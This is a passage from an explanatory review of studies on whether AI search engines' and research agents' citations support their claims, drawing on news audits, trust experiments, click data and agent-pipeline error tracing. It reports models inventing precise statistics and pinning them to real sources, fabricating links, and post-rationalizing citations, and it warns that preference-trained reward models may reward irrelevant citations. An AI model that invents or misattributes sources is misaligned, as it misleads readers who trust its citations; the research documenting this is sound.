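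Copying may explain this. Liu and colleagues compared the engines' sentences with the passages that supported them and found that Bing Chat's were the closest. A copied sentence nearly always has support, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from its search results, so its citations were precise but its answer was of little use. An engine that copies less can address the question better, but it makes more claims that its sources don't support.

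The correlation of −0.96 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is calculated from the averages of only four engines, whose usefulness ratings span just 0.28 points. Liu and colleagues also write that the answers that seem more helpful are often those with inaccurate citations, but a comparison of four engines can't establish this claim about individual answers. Within a single engine, the more useful answers might well have the better citations.

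A safer conclusion is that the raters didn't need good citations to find an answer useful. They rated usefulness before checking any sources, as most readers would, and they gave the highest rating to the engine that left most of its sentences unsupported.

### News and medical questions since 2025

All four products have either changed a great deal since 2023 or disappeared. The most prominent recent audit covers news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. The report covers accuracy, direct quotes, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing and missing context.

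The study found that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with significant faults in 31% of answers, while 20% had major errors of accuracy. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still quoting these figures at a UN event in July 2026. No repeat of the study seems to have appeared by then. The figures describe products from 2025, and newer models may do better.

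Sourcing faults included attributing incorrect information to a news outlet, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. This is worse for the outlet than a missing citation, because readers may blame it for a mistake it didn't make. Counting minor faults, 81% of answers had some kind of problem.

The 31% hides a wide gap between products. Gemini had significant sourcing faults in 72% of its answers, against less than 25% for the other assistants. If each product supplied the same number of answers, the other three averaged

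(4 × 31 − 72) / 3 ≈ 17%

So Gemini alone would account for 18 of the 31 percentage points. The EBU (2025) also found significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers overall, which it attributes mostly to poor sourcing.

In a BBC study from February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems, compared with 37% in the later study. With only two rounds, it is hard to say how much of this improvement will last.

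It would be a mistake to set the EBU's 31% beside the 2023 figures and conclude that citations had improved. Liu and colleagues counted sentences and citations, while the EBU counted whole answers, and a long answer has more chances to contain a fault. Suppose an answer has eight sentences, and each has a 95% chance of being properly sourced, whatever happens in the others. The chance of at least one fault is then

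1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 34%

An engine could source 95% of its sentences properly and still do slightly worse than the EBU's average. If each sentence independently had a 51.5% chance of full support, the 2023 rate, 3.6% of five-sentence answers would have full support in every sentence. In practice, faults cluster in particular answers, and the EBU's journalists counted only significant ones, so these calculations can't convert one study's results into the other's.

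*SourceCheckup* audited chatbots' medical answers by testing whether the cited sources supported the statements in them. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, summarizes the audit as showing that answers with valid links weren't always fully supported, even when the model could retrieve documents.

Unlike AIS, the article also requires a source to be adequate for the reader's situation. A page on the adult dose of a medicine could fully support a sentence about that dose and still be dangerous to someone asking about a child. To judge adequacy, a reader has to consider the type of study, its date, the patients it covered and who published it. Many people who ask a chatbot about their health lack the time, expertise or journal access to do so.

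Other audits focus on which sources appear in answers. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* (2026) examines the sources that ten AI systems show when people in Hungary ask about news, politics and public affairs. An answer can cite every source correctly and still draw on a narrow range of outlets, so this kind of audit could detect a form of cherry-picking that citation precision doesn't measure.

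### Do people prefer answers with more citations?

The audits rely on people paid to open the sources. Ordinary readers can use citations however they like, and a company that studies their preferences learns which answers they favor.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected such preferences on a public website between March and May 2025. Visitors could ask any question, see answers from two anonymous models that could search the web, and vote for the better one. The released dataset contains 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, covering 13 models and 11,650 users in 136 countries. Only about a fifth of the questions were simple factual lookups.

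They analysed the votes with the same kind of formula as WebGPT's reward model, adding features such as length and number of citations. A positive coefficient means answers with more of that feature tended to win. The last column below converts each coefficient into the predicted share of votes for an answer that is one unit ahead on that feature and otherwise equal.

| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Predicted share of votes |
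|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims that the cited page supports | 0.29 | 57% |
| Claims for which the cited page is irrelevant | 0.27 | 57% |
| Claims that the cited page contradicts | not significant | |

(A unit here is a step on a normalized scale, so the table doesn't give the effect of adding one citation.)

Miroyan and colleagues found that people were about as likely to favour an answer with more irrelevant citations as one with more supporting citations. They conclude that users don't distinguish between the two kinds and may be responding to the mere presence of citations.

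This result comes from a smaller sample than the rest, about 800 conversations. A language model split the answers into claims and compared each claim with the page it cited. In the tests of automatic judges, such models often missed support that a person would find. If the model wrongly marked some supporting citations as irrelevant, both groups would contain supporting citations, and their coefficients would be more similar than they should be.

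The irrelevant group was also mixed. Some models had invented a connection between the claim and the page, while in other cases the page covered a related subject or the claim went slightly beyond what the page said. A voter might reasonably find a related page useful even if it doesn't support the exact sentence.

The researchers stress that their analysis is correlational. They did not compare votes for otherwise identical answers with and without irrelevant citations. Longer answers have room for more citations of every kind, and a model that cites many pages may have read more of them. Models that reason before they answer did well in the votes while citing fewer sources than comparable models, so a model doesn't need many citations to do well.

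The kind of source cited also had some influence. With the number of citations held constant, answers that cited technology sites, community platforms such as Substack, or social media did slightly better, and those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. After looking at some of the losing answers, the researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad, or too old for questions about recent events. For one question about sports news, the losing answer cited Wikipedia, while the winner cited the sports section of a news outlet.

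*New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026), a comment piece in the trade publication *Press Gazette*, draws on a survey that links trust in AI answers to the news brands they cite. News publishers have an obvious interest in the influence of familiar names. A respected name is a reasonable clue to the quality of a page, but it doesn't help a reader detect the fault that the EBU found, in which an assistant attributes incorrect information to a news outlet.

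### Trust in answers with random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) controlled which citations people saw, which Search Arena did not do. They recruited 303 people online in March 2024. Each person asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

GPT-4 wrote the answers, and a program cut them to three sentences. Each participant stayed in one group throughout and saw either no citations, one or five. The program found the citations by searching Google with the finished answer, a simple form of post-hoc attribution. For some participants, it then replaced the links with ones found for other people's questions. Each citation appeared only as a number, and hovering over it showed the web address.

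| Citations | Average trust | Answers rated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

One citation raised trust by 0.37 points and five raised it by 0.44, a difference that could be due to chance. Both effects are modest, since ratings within each group typically varied by more than two points either way.

Ding and colleagues also report that even random citations increased trust, but their figures support this only weakly. In a regression that controlled for age, education and other characteristics, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making them random lowered it by 0.27. The net gain of about 0.13 for random citations could easily be due to chance.

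The 0.27-point loss of trust is hard to explain. Participants could tell a random citation from a relevant one only by moving the mouse over it, which they did for about one answer in ten. The checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers. If only checked answers lost trust, they would have had to lose about 2.7 points on average to produce the overall loss. Trust in later answers also did not change significantly after a participant found a random citation.

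Part of the gap between relevant and random citations may come from differences between the people in the two groups. The analysis treats each person's ten ratings as coming from ten people, which makes chance differences between groups look more significant than they are. The same doubt applies to the main result, but less strongly because the effect is larger. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that citation numbers raise trust somewhat, but little evidence on how much the quality of the citations matters.

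People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues interpret this as sceptical people choosing to check, in line with a theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them. But checking could also have lowered trust, for example if the web address was disappointing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because participants rated each answer only once, after they had the chance to check.

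### How often people open the sources

Hovering over a citation number is a very weak check because it shows which website the link leads to, but not whether the page supports the sentence. Records of what people click are better evidence, and the largest set here comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*. Pew analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who agreed to share it. The data cover nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, and 58% of the participants made at least one search that produced an AI summary.

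Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links* reports that when Google showed an AI summary, people clicked a source inside it in 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of those without one. These figures don't prove that the summaries caused the difference, because Google may produce summaries more often for questions that need only a short answer.

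The Decoder's headline gives the figure as 1% of users, but it is 1% of visits. If every participant saw 100 summaries and clicked a source in one of them, 100% of users would have clicked a source, but only in 1% of visits.

A similar confusion affects coverage of a newer survey, the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*. The survey found that 4% of all respondents in 27 countries and regions regularly click through to the sources of AI-generated news, but many of those respondents never use a chatbot for news. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* contrasts this "only 4 percent" with the 44% of chatbot users who trust AI-generated news. About 10% of people worldwide use a chatbot for news each week. If the same proportion held in the surveyed places and all the regular clickers were weekly users, as many as two in five weekly users would click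 regularly. For search engines, the figure is 19% of respondents, but far more people use search engines.

*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The table lists these results and what each one counts.

| Source | What counts as checking | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slashdot, on Pew's data | Clicking a source inside Google's AI summary | 1% of visits |
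| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of cited answers |
| Ding and colleagues | Doing so at least once in ten questions | 42.1% of people who saw citations |
| The Decoder, on the Reuters Institute's survey | Saying that they always or often click from chatbots to sources | 4% of all respondents |
| Reeves | Saying that they click through to links | 25% of ChatGPT users |

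These figures are compatible because many people check occasionally but leave the great majority of answers unchecked. The surveys also depend on people's memory of their own habits, and someone who remembers clicking a few links may say that they click links.

It is often sensible not to check citations, since someone who wants to know when a shop closes has little reason to open three sources. A low overall rate of checking would be less worrying if people checked mainly when the question mattered. Ding and colleagues found no sign of this, as participants were about equally likely to check answers to political, factual and complex questions. But the participants had nothing at stake, so this is weak evidence about how people behave when they are worried about their health or money.

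Professionals may check more. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study of doctors in the United States and the Netherlands, some said they judged an answer by the reliability of its references and the methods behind them. One used Perplexity because it shows its sources. The doctors said checking gave them a sense of security. However, a reliable source supports an answer only if it contains what the answer claims, and a doctor who recognizes the name of a good journal might not check that.

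### Making a check easier

The experiment by Ding and colleagues contains one comparison that bears on design. Of the people who saw one citation per answer, 25% checked at least once, compared with 58% of those who saw five. More citations therefore led more people to check, but each citation received less attention. If every citation in the larger group had been as likely to attract a check as the single one, the share would have been

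1 − 0.75^5 ≈ 76%

Some of the extra checks may also have been accidents, since a mouse is more likely to cross one of five numbers than a single one.

Getting more people to check citations would help only if they could recognize bad ones. Participants who looked at random citations still gave those answers an average of 7.55 out of 10, which was not significantly different from answers without citations. Perhaps they knew that the answers were right, or perhaps a plausible web address was enough to satisfy them. Showing the supporting sentence next to the claim should make the judgement easier, because readers would compare two sentences instead of searching a page, though they would run the same risk of missing context as GopherCite's raters. Quoting systems such as GopherCite and Anthropic's citation feature already produce the text for such an interface.

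### Can a few careful readers protect everyone else?

A citation can help people who never open it. When a printed article or an encyclopedia page has a bad reference, one careful reader can report it, and the correction reaches everyone who reads the page later. If each reader has a probability c of checking, the chance that at least one of N readers does so is

1 − (1 − c)^N

If each reader has a 1% chance of checking a reference (c = 1%), roughly the rate for Google's summaries, the chance that at least one reader checks is 63% with 100 readers and 95% with 300. On a page with thousands of readers, even a much lower rate is enough for someone to look at the references.

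Answer engines weaken this protection because they often write a new answer for each person. If only one person sees an answer, N is 1 and the chance of a check stays at 1%. A reader who finds a fault can ignore the answer or report it to the company, but there may be no shared copy to correct. For the report to help other readers, the company would have to change the system.

Auditors can provide some of the missing protection. They check a sample of answers and publish the error rate, which puts pressure on the company to improve the product for everybody. Citations make the checking much easier, as they did for WebGPT's raters. The BBC's figures fell from 51% to 37%, which is consistent with this pressure working, though the products might have improved anyway.

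Audits do protect readers, but indirectly and on average. A reader can learn from an audit that 72% of an assistant's news answers have sourcing faults, but not which of today's answers have them.

The less favourable view is that citations mainly increase trust in answers without making people check the sources, as Nakano and colleagues feared when they built WebGPT. The evidence on ordinary readers fits this view better. They open very few sources, trust cited answers slightly more, and vote for answers with irrelevant citations about as readily as for those with supporting ones. But the measured rise in trust is less than half a point out of ten and comes from one experiment with shaky statistics. More trust would also be justified if answers with citations were more accurate, but neither Ding nor Miroyan and colleagues set out to measure this.

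The larger risk may come from companies training models on readers' preferences. WebGPT's raters had to read the references before choosing an answer, but visitors to Search Arena could vote without opening any of the cited sources. A reward model trained on such votes would probably score an irrelevant citation almost as highly as a supporting one.

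## Research agents: citations in long reports

OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer a research agent called Deep Research. Their long, cited reports are much harder to check than WebGPT's short answers. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) found an average of 111 supported citations per report from an early version of Google's agent. In many systems, several models also handle a claim before it reaches the reader, and each can change the claim or lose its source.

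### From web page to report

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026 these held the top three open-source places on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks. Each system divides the work among several agents, meaning language models with separate instructions. A searcher finds pages and shortens them into extracts or summaries. A researcher turns that material into notes with citations, and an orchestrator merges the notes into the final report. (MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the report one chapter at a time.)

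Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone. If the report has to say when the invented lighthouse at Carrow Head went electric, an error could enter at any of these steps:

| Step | What goes wrong | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The searcher finds the one page that gives 1931 and misses three that give 1934 | A wrong date that the cited page supports |
| Reading | A summary shortens "voted to replace the oil lamp" to "replaced the oil lamp" | A real page that doesn't support the sentence |
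| Note-taking | A note draws on two pages and cites one | A claim with half of its evidence missing |
| Merging | The orchestrator joins two notes and keeps the links from only one | The same problem, from a different cause |
| Writing | The orchestrator adds a plausible cost for the new lamp | An invented figure with a real citation |

Comparing the finished sentence with the cited page could reveal the last four errors, but not which agent made them. It would miss the first error.

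### Testing each agent against its own inputs

To find the faulty step, Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output only with what that agent received. An agent passes if its sentence follows from its inputs and keeps their citations, even if the inputs were wrong. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, asks four questions in order and stops at the first "no":

1. Do the inputs fully support the sentence? If not, the error is a hallucination.
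2. Do they still support it once the judge has removed every passage without a citation? If not, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. Does the sentence have a citation? If not, the error is uncited output.
4. Do its citations cover the passages it needs? If not, the error is insufficient citations.

For the last question, the judge keeps a passage p only if all of its citations, C(p), also appear among the citations of the sentence s:

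C(p) ⊆ C(s)

Suppose the orchestrator writes that Carrow Head was the last lighthouse on its coast to go electric, in 1934, and cites the museum. One note gives the date and cites the museum. According to another, which cites a coastal survey, the other lighthouses had gone electric by 1930. Together the notes support the sentence, so it passes the first three tests. The fourth test excludes the second note because the sentence doesn't cite the survey. The remaining note doesn't show that Carrow Head was last, so the sentence has insufficient citations.

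This rule can be too strict. If a note cites both the museum page and a newspaper for the year, and the orchestrator keeps only the museum citation, the judge discards the note even though the museum page would be enough.

To trace errors in a finished report, the researchers start with sentences that need a supporting citation but lack one. They test the orchestrator first. If it passes, they test the agent that wrote the note it used, and they keep working back this way until they find an error or reach the original page.

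People labelled 50 of the same sentences, and the judge's label matched theirs 76% of the time. The results below are therefore estimates, and they are less certain where an error has to be traced through several agents.

### Where the errors began

The researchers ran the three systems on 20 questions and sampled between 110 and 200 outputs from each agent. The table shows how often each agent made a mistake and how many of the errors in the final reports began with that agent.

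| System | Agent | Outputs with a mistake | Share of final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher, extracts from one page | 3.8% | 0% |
| | Searcher, summaries of several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| | Orchestrator | 30.9% | **84.7%** |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries of one page | 0.9% | 0% |
| | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| | Orchestrator | 16.8% | **52.6%** |
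| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries of one page | 14.9% | 0% |
| | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
| | Orchestrator | 92.5% | **100%** |

Agents that handled one page at a time made few mistakes, while agents that combined several pages made many. The agents also ran on different models, which may explain part of the difference.

AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences but accounts for only 14.8% of the final errors. One reason is that many notes never reach the report. Another is that the tracing method works backwards from the report and stops at the first faulty agent. If a researcher invents a date and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method records only the dropped citation. Fixing the orchestrator could therefore expose errors that began earlier.

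The three systems also fail in different ways. Citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, with marks such as [Note: 02e74b] that readers can't interpret, but this should be easy to fix.

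TrajectoryKit, which uses a small open model in every role, has a more serious problem: 95% of its final errors were hallucinations. Typically, the orchestrator attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it. Yet its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on DeepResearch Bench's measure of quality, which covers comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability. Du and colleagues clean up the citations before the judge reads the report, so a well-written report can score well even if its figures are invented.

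Hirsch and colleagues also give examples of errors that passed through several agents. In one, AI-Q's search tool wrote that a new US Space Force office would share tracking data with NASA and others through joint databases. The claim did not appear in any page the tool had retrieved. The researcher repeated it and attached links to real articles, and the orchestrator accurately summarized the researcher's note. In another, the researcher invented a procedure for Google's cloud software, including commands, and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator shortened this to a vague sentence about scheduling, which is harder to recognize as false.

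### Two small repairs

The researchers tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the extracts from the cited pages instead of the researcher agent's notes. The other added a line to its instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
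| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes require few resources, and neither seems to harm the report. But the recall figures have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so a gain of 5 points could be due to chance. Using the same questions for each version makes the comparison more sensitive than those standard errors suggest, but the paper reports no paired test. After the added instruction, the orchestrator's share of the errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%.

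### Working links and unsupported claims

Hirsch and colleagues needed each system's internal logs. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, needed only the finished reports. The researchers, who work at PwC, gave 14 models a web search tool and asked them to write cited reports. They took their queries from DeepResearch Bench and from BrowseComp, a benchmark for web-browsing agents. A program then paired each sentence with its links, fetched the pages and applied three checks:

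- **Link works:** the page loads, without an error, a timeout or a block.
- **Relevant:** a judge model decides whether the page covers the same topic as the sentence.
- **Supported:** a judge model decides whether the page backs up the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence.

The paper calls the last result "factual accuracy", but the check compares a sentence only with its cited page, so it measures whether the page supports the sentence. "Success" in the table is the share of queries for which the model produced a report with valid citations.

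| Model | Success | Link works | Relevant | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | **76.8%** |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
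| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4's links almost always lead to a page on the right subject, but according to the judge, the page supports the sentence that cites it less than half of the time. Newer models didn't always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

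Onweller and colleagues suggest that models lose accuracy when they cite more, because they have to keep track of more passages. GPT-5 Mini produced the most cited statements, 1,272, and had the lowest support of the commercial models. Their explanation is a reasonable guess, but the models differ in many other ways.

### How strict was the support check?

The support figures are probably too low, because several of the study's rules count against the models. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every earlier uncited sentence in the passage. Suppose a paragraph describes the Carrow Head lighthouse, explains how oil lamps worked and ends with the date of the electric light, citing the museum. If the museum's page doesn't explain how oil lamps worked, the sentence about them fails, although the writer may not have meant the citation to cover it. This rule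 would lower scores more for a model that cites once per paragraph than for one that cites a source for every sentence, so part of the gap between models may reflect how often they cite.

The judge also had to fail any sentence it was uncertain about. The researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it was wrong. Such judges often miss support that a person would find.

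The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps 800 words. The paper gives no limit for the support judge. If the same limit applied, any claim supported only by later text on the page would have failed.

The sample also seems smaller than the paper states. Onweller and colleagues report 130 queries, but no whole number of successes out of 130 gives 83.3% or 16.7%. Every success rate in the table is possible with 30 queries. For example, 25 out of 30 is 83.3% and 5 out of 30 is 16.7%. Each model may therefore have answered only 30 queries, or some multiple of 30.

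The main finding is still plausible. The same judge passed 76.8% of Claude Opus 4.5's citations, so a high score is possible under the rules. But the 47.7% for GPT-5.4 is probably lower than the share of its claims that a careful reader would accept.

### Does more searching weaken support?

Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make before writing. The table shows the share of citations that passed the support check.

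| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links kept working and pages stayed relevant at least 92% of the time throughout. The paper reports an average drop in support of 42%, but this is actually 42 percentage points, the average of a 61.9-point drop for GPT-5.4 and a 22.1-point drop for Claude Opus 4.6. Relative to their starting scores, GPT-5.4 lost 79% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 28%.

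The researchers call this information overload. It fits Hirsch and colleagues' finding that agents made more mistakes when they combined several pages. The evidence for overload is thin, however, because the researchers give no sample sizes for the depth test. The 78.6% figure could come from as few as 14 citations (11 supported), and the 80.0% figure from as few as 5 (4 supported). With 14 citations, the standard error would be about 11 points.

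The lower scores for GPT-5.4 are based on more data. If every citation went through all three checks, its scores must be based on at least 98 citations at 10 calls and at least 120 at 150 calls. Chance differences between individual citations would then be very unlikely to explain a fall from 45.9% to 16.7%. But in the main test, Onweller and colleagues checked 2,159 of GPT-5.4's links, or about 72 per report if there were 30 reports. So 120 citations might come from only two reports, and one difficult question could lower the score a great deal.

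A lower rate of support also doesn't necessarily make a report less useful. Suppose a brief search produces 10 cited claims, 8 of them supported, and a long search produces 40, of which 23 are supported. The rate falls from 80% to 58%, but the reader gets 15 more supported claims and 15 more unsupported ones. Which report is more useful depends on whether anyone will check the claims.

### Invented links and dead links

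Onweller and colleagues found that few links failed in their tests of commercial models. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found more failures in older systems. They also tried to separate links that a model had made up from links to pages that had since disappeared.

A program requested each page and recorded whether it loaded. If it didn't, the program looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. A failed link with a saved copy once led to a real page, so the researchers call it stale. They treat a failed link with no copy as hallucinated:

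hallucinated links = failed links − stale links

They applied this to more than 23,000 links in ten systems' reports, which Du and colleagues had collected for DeepResearch Bench. The table includes both research agents and four of the eight models with a search tool.

| System | Links | Failed | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
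| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

Most of the failed links from OpenAI's agent led to pages that had once existed, which suggests that it had retrieved them. None of the failed links from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had ever been in the archive, so those models may have written some addresses from memory or by imitating familiar patterns. However, the figures for GPT-4.1 are based on only about 18 failed links.

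Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent links more often than models with a search tool (10.7% against 4.8%). The agents' average depends almost entirely on Gemini, which supplied nearly three-quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

The paper describes its rates of invented links as lower bounds, but gaps in the archive can inflate them. If the Carrow Head museum closed its website and the Wayback Machine had never saved it, a real link to the site would count as invented. The reports date from 2025, so some pages probably disappeared between the writing and the check.

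The researchers have reasons to think they missed some failures. One is that they left out pages that block automated visitors. This can't have hidden many failures, because when they opened a sample of the blocked pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live or on a working site.

In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 answered ExpertQA's specialist questions with search enabled. Links failed most often in theology (11.4%) and least often in business (5.4%). Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate was 17.4% in medicine and 4.0% in mathematics. These figures may reflect the search engines more than how the models cite, because the researchers took the links from the providers' search records, which can include pages that the answer never cited.

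### Letting a model check its own links

Rao and colleagues turned their method into a tool called urlhealth, which labels a link as live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown. They gave it to three models answering 435 ExpertQA questions so that each could test its links and replace the bad ones.

| Model | Failed links without the tool | Failed links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
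| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

Those are large improvements for an 83-line program, but the figures exclude links that the tool labels unknown, which made up 10% to 20% of the total. A browser check of similar links suggested that about one in nine was dead. The paper also reports that 1.8% of all links GPT-5.1 proposed were likely hallucinated, so the 0.6% presumably covers only its final answers.

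The tool helps only if the model acts on the result. In an early trial, the much smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged, and 48 invented links remained after up to 14 rounds of correction.

Removing invented links is worthwhile but doesn't improve support by itself. A model could replace an invented address with a live page on the same subject that doesn't contain the claim. GPT-5.4 had only one failed link among the 2,159 that Onweller and colleagues checked, but it still failed the support check more than half the time.

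### Why benchmarks give such different figures

Du and colleagues tested older systems than Onweller and colleagues did, but reported much better citation support. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash extract each statement and its link from a report, merge duplicates, and decide whether the linked page gave enough evidence for the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of statement-link pairs that passed.

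| Research agent | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | **90.2%** | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | **111.2** |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |

Rao and colleagues summarize these results as 78% to 94%, but the 94% is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a search tool, which isn't a research agent. Another model with search, from Perplexity, scored 39.4%.

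The percentages also hide how many bad citations a reader will meet. If a report has E supported citations and an accuracy of a, the number of unsupported ones is roughly

E × (1 − a) / a

This gives about 25 per report for Gemini and 3 for Perplexity.

Benchmarks can correctly give the same paragraph different scores, largely because they count different things. Suppose a four-sentence paragraph about Carrow Head has a citation only on the last sentence, and the cited page supports the second and fourth. If DeepResearch Bench's judge pairs only the last sentence with the link, accuracy is 100%. Onweller and colleagues' program would apply the link to all four sentences and find support for two, or 50%. ALCE's citation recall, which counts any sentence without its own citation as unsupported, would be 25%.

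The standard of proof also differs. Du and colleagues asked whether a page gave enough evidence, while Onweller and colleagues checked each fact and failed anything uncertain. Du and colleagues' main comparison with human raters covered report quality, not the citation check, so it doesn't show which standard is closer to a careful reader's.

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, uses tasks based on real requests to the company's research agent. Rao and colleagues report that the best system reached 65% for citation quality. DRACO grades reports against rubrics rather than measuring the share of citations that pass a support check, so the 65% can't be compared directly with the other figures. Steel.dev, which runs a leaderboard for the benchmark, warns that changing the judge model can move overall scores by 10 to 25 points.

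Rubrics can also reward a report for identifying a required source, which is one of the criteria in *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and work tasks. A report that cites a different page might fail this criterion even if that page supports the claim.

Some agents score badly on citations mainly because they hardly cite anything. *DREAM* (2026) tested an open agent from Smolagents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 4.8 for citation integrity because it rarely linked claims to sources. Its factuality score, 58.2, was the highest of the three agents tested. An agent like this could still get high citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench if its few citations were sound.

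Developers have replaced most of the models in these studies, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which includes an evaluation from September 2026, recommends giving a report's length alongside its number of supported citations, because an agent could otherwise appear to improve by writing more.

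## Removal tests: whether the model used the source it cites

Suppose a model learned in training that the lighthouse at Carrow Head (an invented example) was converted to electricity in 1934. A search returns the museum's page, which gives the same year, and the model writes the year and cites the page. The text could be identical whether the year came from training or from the page.

To test whether a model used the source it cites, researchers change the documents, run the model again and see what happens to the answer or its citations. Comparing the answer with the cited page can't show whether the model used it.

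Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the model had the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. If the model answers from memory and then cites a document that seems to match, they call the citation post-rationalized. In their example, a model has memorized that Berlin is the capital of Germany and can cite either a document that contains this fact or one that describes Berlin's nightlife as the best. A reader can see the mistake if the model cites the nightlife document, but can't tell from a citation to the other document that the model answered from memory.

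Post-hoc attribution can't meet this definition, so Wallat and colleagues tested a model that cites documents it has already read.

### Pasting the answer's words into another document

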